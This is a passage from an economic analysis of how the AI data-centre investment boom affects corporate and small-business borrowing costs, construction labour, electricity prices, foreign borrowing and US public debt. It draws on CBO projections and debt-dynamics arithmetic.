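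In early November the average investment-grade spread was about 0.89 percentage points, just below its March high, and Goldman's strategists thought it was more likely to widen than to narrow by early December. They forecast that in 2027 hyperscalers will sell $440 billion of bonds directly and finance another $300 billion or so through data centre projects. When an AI company offers a generous yield on a very large bond, existing bonds become less attractive, so their yields have to rise too.

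Borrowing costs differ widely among riskier companies. High-yield bonds paid an average of about 3.2 percentage points more than Treasuries in early November, far below the ten points of late 2002. EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026) reports that companies rated CCC, near the bottom of the scale, paid more than 12 points over Treasuries later that month. With Treasury yields near 5%, those companies would borrow at roughly 17% a year, which few businesses can afford for long.

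The AI companies' bonds did not cause most of this. Investors who buy Microsoft's debt rarely consider lending to a company close to default, so the two companies hardly compete for the same money. The gap widened while the S&P 500 fell nearly 10%, and lenders usually avoid their weakest borrowers during such falls. Investment-grade spreads widened by only 0.11 points in the same period. AI may still contribute through interest rates generally, because a company that refinances low-interest debt from 2021 now pays a higher Treasury yield as well as a higher spread.

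Small firms mostly borrow from banks, and their loan rates often follow the prime rate, which banks usually set three percentage points above the top of the Fed's target range. With that range at 3.75–4%, the prime rate is 7%. A small builder or restaurant is therefore more exposed to the Fed's response to inflation than to the supply of 30-year bonds. In early December investors thought another rate rise at the Fed's next meeting had become more likely.

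Medium-sized companies that borrow from private credit funds compete more directly with AI companies for loans. These funds had lent about $200 billion to AI-related companies by 2025, or 8% of their total lending, up from less than 2% in 2016. But there is little evidence that this lending has cut off other borrowers. A fund that limits how much it lends to any one sector will also reach its limit for AI long before it runs out of money for companies in other sectors.

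### Workers, materials and electricity

Baker thinks that competition for workers and materials now displaces more investment than interest rates do. He points to widespread reports that businesses can't find construction workers, and to the fall in spending on structures other than data centres since the start of 2025.

Another explanation for the fall in other construction is that a boom in building chip and clean-energy factories, created by federal subsidies, was ending just as data centres took off. Some factory crews were therefore free to move to data centres. Goldman's building-materials analysts have also heard of hardly any severe shortages.

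Wage pressure is concentrated in particular trades. Nationally, construction pay rose only about one percentage point faster than average pay over the past year, and Goldman found no clear acceleration in the states where data centres cluster. Pay rose faster for electricians and for workers on commercial buildings and power plants. Even if the average effect is small, a school district or hospital that needs an electrician may wait months or pay much more where data centres make up half of all commercial construction.

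Goldman expects competition for construction workers to intensify in a year or two, because subsidised factory building will eventually stop shrinking and releasing workers. Local politics may ease that competition. After Democrats' victories in November's elections, Goldman's economists thought that state and local moratoriums could affect about 45% of planned American data centre capacity. Moratoriums would free crews for other builders in those places, while data centre work might move to states that still allow it.

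Higher prices pass some of the burden to businesses that do not compete with data centres for electricians. Steel makers complain that data centres raise their electricity costs, while data centre construction raises the price of steel. Both add to the cost of building a warehouse. The National's *AI boom adds to inflation pressure as data centre energy costs surge* (2026) reports price pressure on concrete as well. Baker finds that real investment in equipment other than computers has barely grown in two years.

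Electricity works differently from most materials because buyers share one grid:

1. A data centre connects to the grid, and demand for power rises.
2. Where prices come from a wholesale market, operators turn to costlier power stations to meet the extra demand. The most expensive one in use sets the price that all buyers pay.
3. The utility builds new lines and power stations, and regulators may let it spread the cost over all its customers.
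4. Households pay larger bills and have less to spend on other things, even though they have borrowed nothing.

American electricity use has grown by an average of 2.1% a year over the past five years, after 15 years of little growth, and the US Energy Information Administration attributes this largely to data centres. Dutta warned in 2025 that electricity bills were rising substantially in parts of the Midwest and Southeast. The consultancy Rystad Energy estimates that data centres will add more than 100 gigawatts of American demand between 2024 and 2035, equal to about a fifth of the country's average electricity use today.

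The effect on overall inflation is less certain. In June, Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, attributed the recent surge to tariffs and energy costs, not AI. McKay thinks AI could affect prices for longer than a one-off tariff would, because companies may keep building data centres for years. A central bank can ignore a single jump in prices, but repeated jumps caused by shortages of steel and electricity might lead it to raise interest rates, which would increase borrowing costs for home buyers too.

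### Borrowing from abroad

Foreign saving is the main reason other American borrowers have not had to cut back more. It finances the country's net imports of computers, parts and chips, which are about 1.5% of GDP. If Americans had to finance these imports from their own saving, real interest rates would be about 0.9 percentage points higher, based on the middle row of the example in the first section.

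Baker puts the inflation-adjusted trade deficit at an annual rate of $1.32 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, close to the record set in early 2025, when importers rushed to beat tariffs. Imports grew at an annual rate of 19.7%, led by chips and related products.

Asian chip exporters provide part of the foreign saving, in effect lending their customers money to buy the chips. Export prices have risen faster than import prices in Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore, so these countries' incomes have grown considerably more than their output. Few companies receive the gains. Five firms earned 43% of Korea's export revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27% two years earlier. Such concentrated profits tend to be saved for a while, and some return to the United States when companies and central banks buy dollar assets.

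Foreign savers hurt American exporters when they bid up the dollar to buy American assets, as they did in the 1990s. Exports fell at an annual rate of 5.4% in the third quarter, with declines in farm products, cars and foreign tourism. The AI boom may have contributed, but trade disputes and a fall in visits to the United States are at least as likely to be the cause.

Borrowers in other countries also face higher interest rates, because the world as a whole cannot borrow from outside. Goldman's $600 billion is 2% of American GDP but only about 0.5% of world output. If money moved freely between countries and savers everywhere responded as in the first section's example, real interest rates would rise by 0.3 points around the world instead of by 1.2 points in the United States alone. A house buyer in Germany or a road builder in Indonesia would then face nearly the same increase as an American,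 although neither country builds many of the data centres. Money does not move that freely, so rates probably rise by more than 0.3 points in the United States and by less elsewhere.

European companies face more direct competition, since hyperscalers now sell large bonds in euros and sterling. Risky euro bonds returned 1% less than government bonds in the first ten months of 2026, while risky dollar bonds matched them. Goldman's strategists think euro spreads could return to their April 2025 levels if conditions worsen. Investment-grade companies then paid 1.28 percentage points over government bonds, and risky ones paid 4.46.

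Countries that build their own data centres with imported chips compete with the hyperscalers for the same hardware, but they usually have less cash and borrow at higher interest rates. They pay higher prices for the chips, and Aldasoro and colleagues find that the purchasing power of these countries' exports has tended to weaken.

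## What the boom means for public debt

The federal government is the largest American borrower, so higher interest rates cost it more than anyone else. It also taxes almost everyone's income, so it collects more revenue if AI makes the economy grow faster.

### Interest rates against growth

Economists usually measure a government's debt relative to GDP, which is a rough guide to the income it can tax. The ratio changes each year by approximately

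Δd = (r − g) × d + p

Here d is debt as a percentage of GDP, r is the average interest rate the government pays on all its debt, g is the growth rate of GDP in current dollars, and p is the primary deficit (the deficit before interest) as a percentage of GDP. Interest adds to the debt, while growth makes the debt smaller relative to the economy. If r equals g, the ratio rises by the primary deficit alone.

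The table assumes debt of 100% of GDP and a primary deficit of 2%.

| Case | r | g | (r − g) × d | Yearly change in the debt ratio (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI boom | 4% | 4% | 0 | +2.0 |
| AI raises r by 1 point and g by 0.5 | 5% | 4.5% | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| AI raises r by 1 point and g by 1.5 | 5% | 5.5% | −0.5 | +1.5 |

The last two rows apply only once the Treasury has refinanced its old debt. Existing bonds keep paying their original rate, so r rises slowly, while faster growth immediately lowers the whole ratio. If the Treasury refinanced a fifth of its debt each year and both changes began together, the government in the second row would be better off for the first two years.

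But rates can rise years before growth does, because companies borrow and shareholders spend in anticipation of it. Suppose new borrowing immediately costs one point more, but growth rises by 1.5 points only after five years. With a fifth of the debt refinanced each year, the extra interest adds 0.2 points of GDP to the debt in the first year, 0.4 in the second, and 3 points in total by the end of the fifth. The debt ratio then improves by 0.5 points a year relative to no boom, so making up the loss takes another six years. If the growth never comes, the ratio worsens by a further point every year. Miller (2026), in *Persistently Higher Treasury Yields Could Add Trillions to the Debt*, warns of this last case, in which the interest bill rises without the revenue to pay it.

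### The official projections

CBO (2026) projected in February that, under current law, the federal deficit would grow from $1.9 trillion in the 2026 fiscal year (5.8% of GDP) to $3.1 trillion in 2036 (6.7%). The primary deficit, which excludes interest, would shrink slightly, from 2.6% of GDP to 2.1%, so interest accounts for the whole increase in the deficit as a share of GDP. Federal debt held by the public would rise from 101% of GDP to 120%, above the record of 106% set in 1946.

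CBO projects that net interest will rise from 3.3% of GDP in 2026 to 4.6% in 2036. Its figures imply that the average interest rate on government debt is now about 3.3% and would be about 3.9% in 2036, when GDP would be growing at nearly the same rate. Interest payments would total $20 trillion over the period (Pringle, 2026). They would take 26% of federal revenue in 2036, up from 19% in 2026 and 9% in 2021 (House Budget Committee, 2026).

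CBO's debt projections already look too low. CBO assumed that the ten-year Treasury yield would average 4.1% in 2026, and CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gave a two-thirds chance of a yield between 3.5% and 4.8%. By early December, inflation and war, as well as borrowing, had pushed the yield above 5%. CBO also counted on tariffs to reduce deficits by $3.0 trillion, but courts have since ruled many of them illegal. Refunds alone may cost about $170 billion, according to Econbrowser's *Why the February CBO Baseline Debt Will Be Off*.

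The next table shows the extra debt that higher interest rates would cause by 2036. The first and third increases come from CBO's October analysis, as reported in *CBO Finds Rising Rates Could Explode the Debt* (2026) by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a Washington group that campaigns for smaller deficits. CRFB calculated the second using CBO's tool in *1% Higher Interest Rates Add $3.5 Trillion in Debt*.

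| Interest rates through 2036 | Extra borrowing | Debt in 2036 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| As CBO projected in February | none | 120 |
| 0.5 points higher | nearly $2 trillion | 124 |
| 1 point higher | $3.5 trillion | 128 |
| 1.5 points higher | $6 trillion | 133 |

Treasury yields are now about a point above CBO's assumption, so the third row shows what happens if they stay there.

Higher interest rates would add much more to the debt over thirty years. CBO projects debt of 175% of GDP in 2056, or 222% if interest rates gradually rise to one percentage point above its baseline. In that case, the economy would also be 3% smaller. These figures come from a CBO letter to Senator Jeff Merkley, quoted in *CBO Issues Scary As Hell New Debt Projections* (2026), a press release from the Senate Budget Committee's Democrats.

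More debt also raises interest rates, which adds further to the debt. CBO estimates that each extra percentage point of debt relative to GDP eventually raises the ten-year yield by almost 2 basis points, through a higher natural rate and a small rise in the term premium. An extra 8 points of debt in 2036 would raise yields by a further, modest 0.15 percentage points or so, and an extra 47 points in 2056 would raise them by almost another full point.

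### What faster growth would do

CBO's February projections include an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth each year from AI over the next decade. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate what would happen if AI added more. Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told Columbia Gorge News that he would now assume a bigger boost than 0.1 points, though he doubts that anybody can know the real number.

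In the first scenario, business-sector productivity grows by an extra 0.5 percentage points a year for thirty years, and everyone's income rises in proportion. GDP ends up 16% higher, and debt reaches about 136% of GDP in 2056 instead of 175%. That is still well above today's 101%.

The 39-point gain has three parts:

- 30 points come from government programmes growing more slowly than GDP. For example, Social Security pensions rise with prices, not wages, once a person has retired.
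- 7 points come from the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt.
- 2 points come from tax revenue rising slightly faster than GDP, as higher incomes push people into higher tax brackets.

The second part is small because Dynan and her co-authors follow CBO in assuming that interest rates rise by about as much as productivity growth does. GDP growth also rises by about half a point, so the gap between interest rates and growth (r − g) hardly changes. If rates did not rise, debt would be another 12 points lower. If they rose by 1.5 points for each point of growth, as in Rachel's model, the reduction in debt would shrink by roughly 6 points, to 33.

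Older estimates were similar. In 2025 CBO calculated that an extra 0.5 points of productivity growth would hold debt at 113% of GDP, according to The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025). That was 43 points below its baseline of 156% in 2055, which predated the 2025 tax cuts.

### The bondholders' bet

Lustig, Kung and Paron argue in thetwocents that Treasury bondholders gain from faster productivity growth. Their argument relies on revenue rising by much more than spending, whereas Dynan and her co-authors find that almost none of the government's gain comes from revenue. The two accounts are consistent because the first measures revenue and spending in dollars and the second measures them as shares of GDP. When GDP rises by 10%, tax revenue in dollars rises by slightly more than 10% and spending rises by much less, so as a share of GDP, revenue barely changes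 and spending falls.

Lustig and his co-authors calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%. An extra 0.5 points would raise it by $6.5 trillion. Uncertainty about growth also raises the debt's value, because an increase in growth adds more than an equal decrease takes away.

A Treasury bond pays the same number of dollars whether or not AI succeeds, so its owner gains only if yields fall. For that to happen, lower expected inflation and a smaller term premium must outweigh any rise in real interest rates. The calculation assumes that real rates rise by one point for each point of productivity growth, which cuts the gain from $2.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion. At that rate, a rise of about two points for each point of growth would eliminate the gain. The Ramsey rule with θ = 2 implies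 a two-point rise, but economists cannot estimate the response precisely enough to say whether bondholders would gain.

The government can repay its bonds only out of future primary surpluses, so the value of the debt also depends on surpluses that are decades away. CBO's projected primary balances over the next thirty years have a present value of minus $12.5 trillion, so investors must be counting on large surpluses after 2055. Lustig and his co-authors set those later surpluses to match the current market value of the debt. Their estimate therefore shows how growth would change the value of the bonds, but not whether the bonds are worth their price today.

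### Who receives the gains, and who spends them

Workers pay income and payroll taxes on their wages, while owners of capital usually pay less. A 2024 study by the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, found an effective tax rate of around 5% on capital gains, according to Fortune (2026). If AI moves income from wages to profits, tax revenue could grow more slowly than GDP.

*How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, a summary of a paper by Dynan and her co-authors, estimates that the tax rate on capital income is more than 40% below the rate on income overall. The average federal rate is about 21%, so the rate on capital income would be 12% or less. If 5% of GDP moved from wages to profits, the government would lose tax revenue of at least 0.4% of GDP a year, or roughly $140 billion.

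| Extra productivity growth a year | Who receives the extra income | Debt in 2056 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| None (CBO's projection) | | 175 |
| 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion | 136 |
| 0.5 points | The richest fifth, as wages and profits | 126 |
| 1 point | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126 |

Higher inequality alone helps the budget, because richer people pay higher tax rates. A shift of income to capital hurts the budget so much that, in the last row of the table, doubling the extra productivity growth does not reduce debt any further.

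The Yale Budget Lab estimates that even optimistic AI growth would raise extra revenue equal to only about a tenth of the projected $2.2 trillion deficit (Axios, *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*, 2026). That gain could be roughly half as large by 2030 if AI replaces workers and shifts income to capital (Business Report, *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America's debt?*).

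Governments may also spend whatever they gain. Most of the improvement in Dynan and her co-authors' first scenario comes from letting programmes shrink relative to the economy, which Congress has rarely allowed. Relative to GDP, defence spending has shown no trend over the past three decades, and other spending that Congress sets each year has shown no trend over the past six decades. If all non-interest spending kept pace with GDP, only about 9 of the 39 points of improvement would remain. That is the extreme case, because it would require Congress to raise pensions.

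Congress could also cut taxes. The surpluses of the late 1990s disappeared within a few years, partly because of the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003. Lustig and his co-authors see a repeat as the obvious risk to bondholders. Elmendorf said that faster growth could improve the budget if nobody responded to AI's disruptions, but added, "That's not what I think would happen as a political matter."

Some public spending would rise without any new law. According to The News International, Kent Smetters, director of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, expects AI to have a tiny effect on American debt over a decade, partly because Social Security benefits for new claimants rise with average wages. This link to wages matters more over thirty years than over ten, since most people who will draw pensions in the next decade have already retired or soon will. The Cato Institute (2026) adds that AI could lengthen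 lives, which would raise spending on pensions and health care.

### AI's pressure beside the government's own

CBO's figure of almost 2 basis points for each percentage point on the debt-to-GDP ratio allows a comparison of the government's effect on yields with AI's. If the interest rate on government debt equals the economy's growth rate, running a deficit larger by 1% of GDP every year adds ten points to the debt ratio over a decade and raises the ten-year yield by nearly 0.2 percentage points. Gimbel (2026), of the Yale Budget Lab, said in testimony to the US Senate that fiscal policy since 2015 had raised the debt projected ten years ahead by about 49 points of GDP.

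| Source of pressure | Estimated rise in yields (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Fiscal policy since 2015 (49 points of projected debt) | almost 1.0 |
| Further rise in debt, 2026–2036 (19 points) | almost 0.4 |
| AI companies' bonds in 2026 | 0.05–0.3 |
| AI companies' bonds and AI's extra demand together | 0.3–0.7 |

The first two rows partly overlap, because some of the debt that Congress has approved is still to come. The last row is the previous section's estimate for mortgage rates, which applies to Treasury yields only if lenders' margins have not changed. The government's figures could be too high, since news about deficits explains only about a fifth of the rise in the natural rate since 2020. They could also be too low, since recent research cited by CBO suggests that debt may have a sizeable effect on the term premium.

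AI's effect on yields is therefore probably smaller than that of a decade of tax cuts and spending increases, but about as large as that of the debt the government is due to add over the next ten years. Government borrowing displaces more investment, however. Each extra point of debt lowers private investment by almost 0.1% a year, so 19 points would lower it by about 1.7%, or more than $90 billion at today's level. Goldman estimated that AI currently displaces about $50 billion.

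If AI kept interest rates half a point higher through 2036, the government would borrow nearly $2 trillion more. By the CBO rule that Lustig and his co-authors use, each extra 0.1 points of annual productivity growth improves the budget by about $530 billion over a decade, before any change in interest costs. AI would have to add nearly 0.4 points a year, starting now, to offset the higher rates. That is about four times what CBO assumes, though it is near the bottom of the 0.3 to 0.9 points that Barr cited. If the extra growth began only in 2031, AI would have to add well over one point a year to offset the higher rates by 2036.

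Governments elsewhere have less to gain. If AI raised interest rates around the world by 0.3 points, a country with debt of 100% of GDP would eventually pay an extra 0.3% of GDP in interest every year, whether or not it had any AI companies to tax. Its businesses would have to use AI well enough to raise growth by 0.3 points to keep its debt ratio on the same path.
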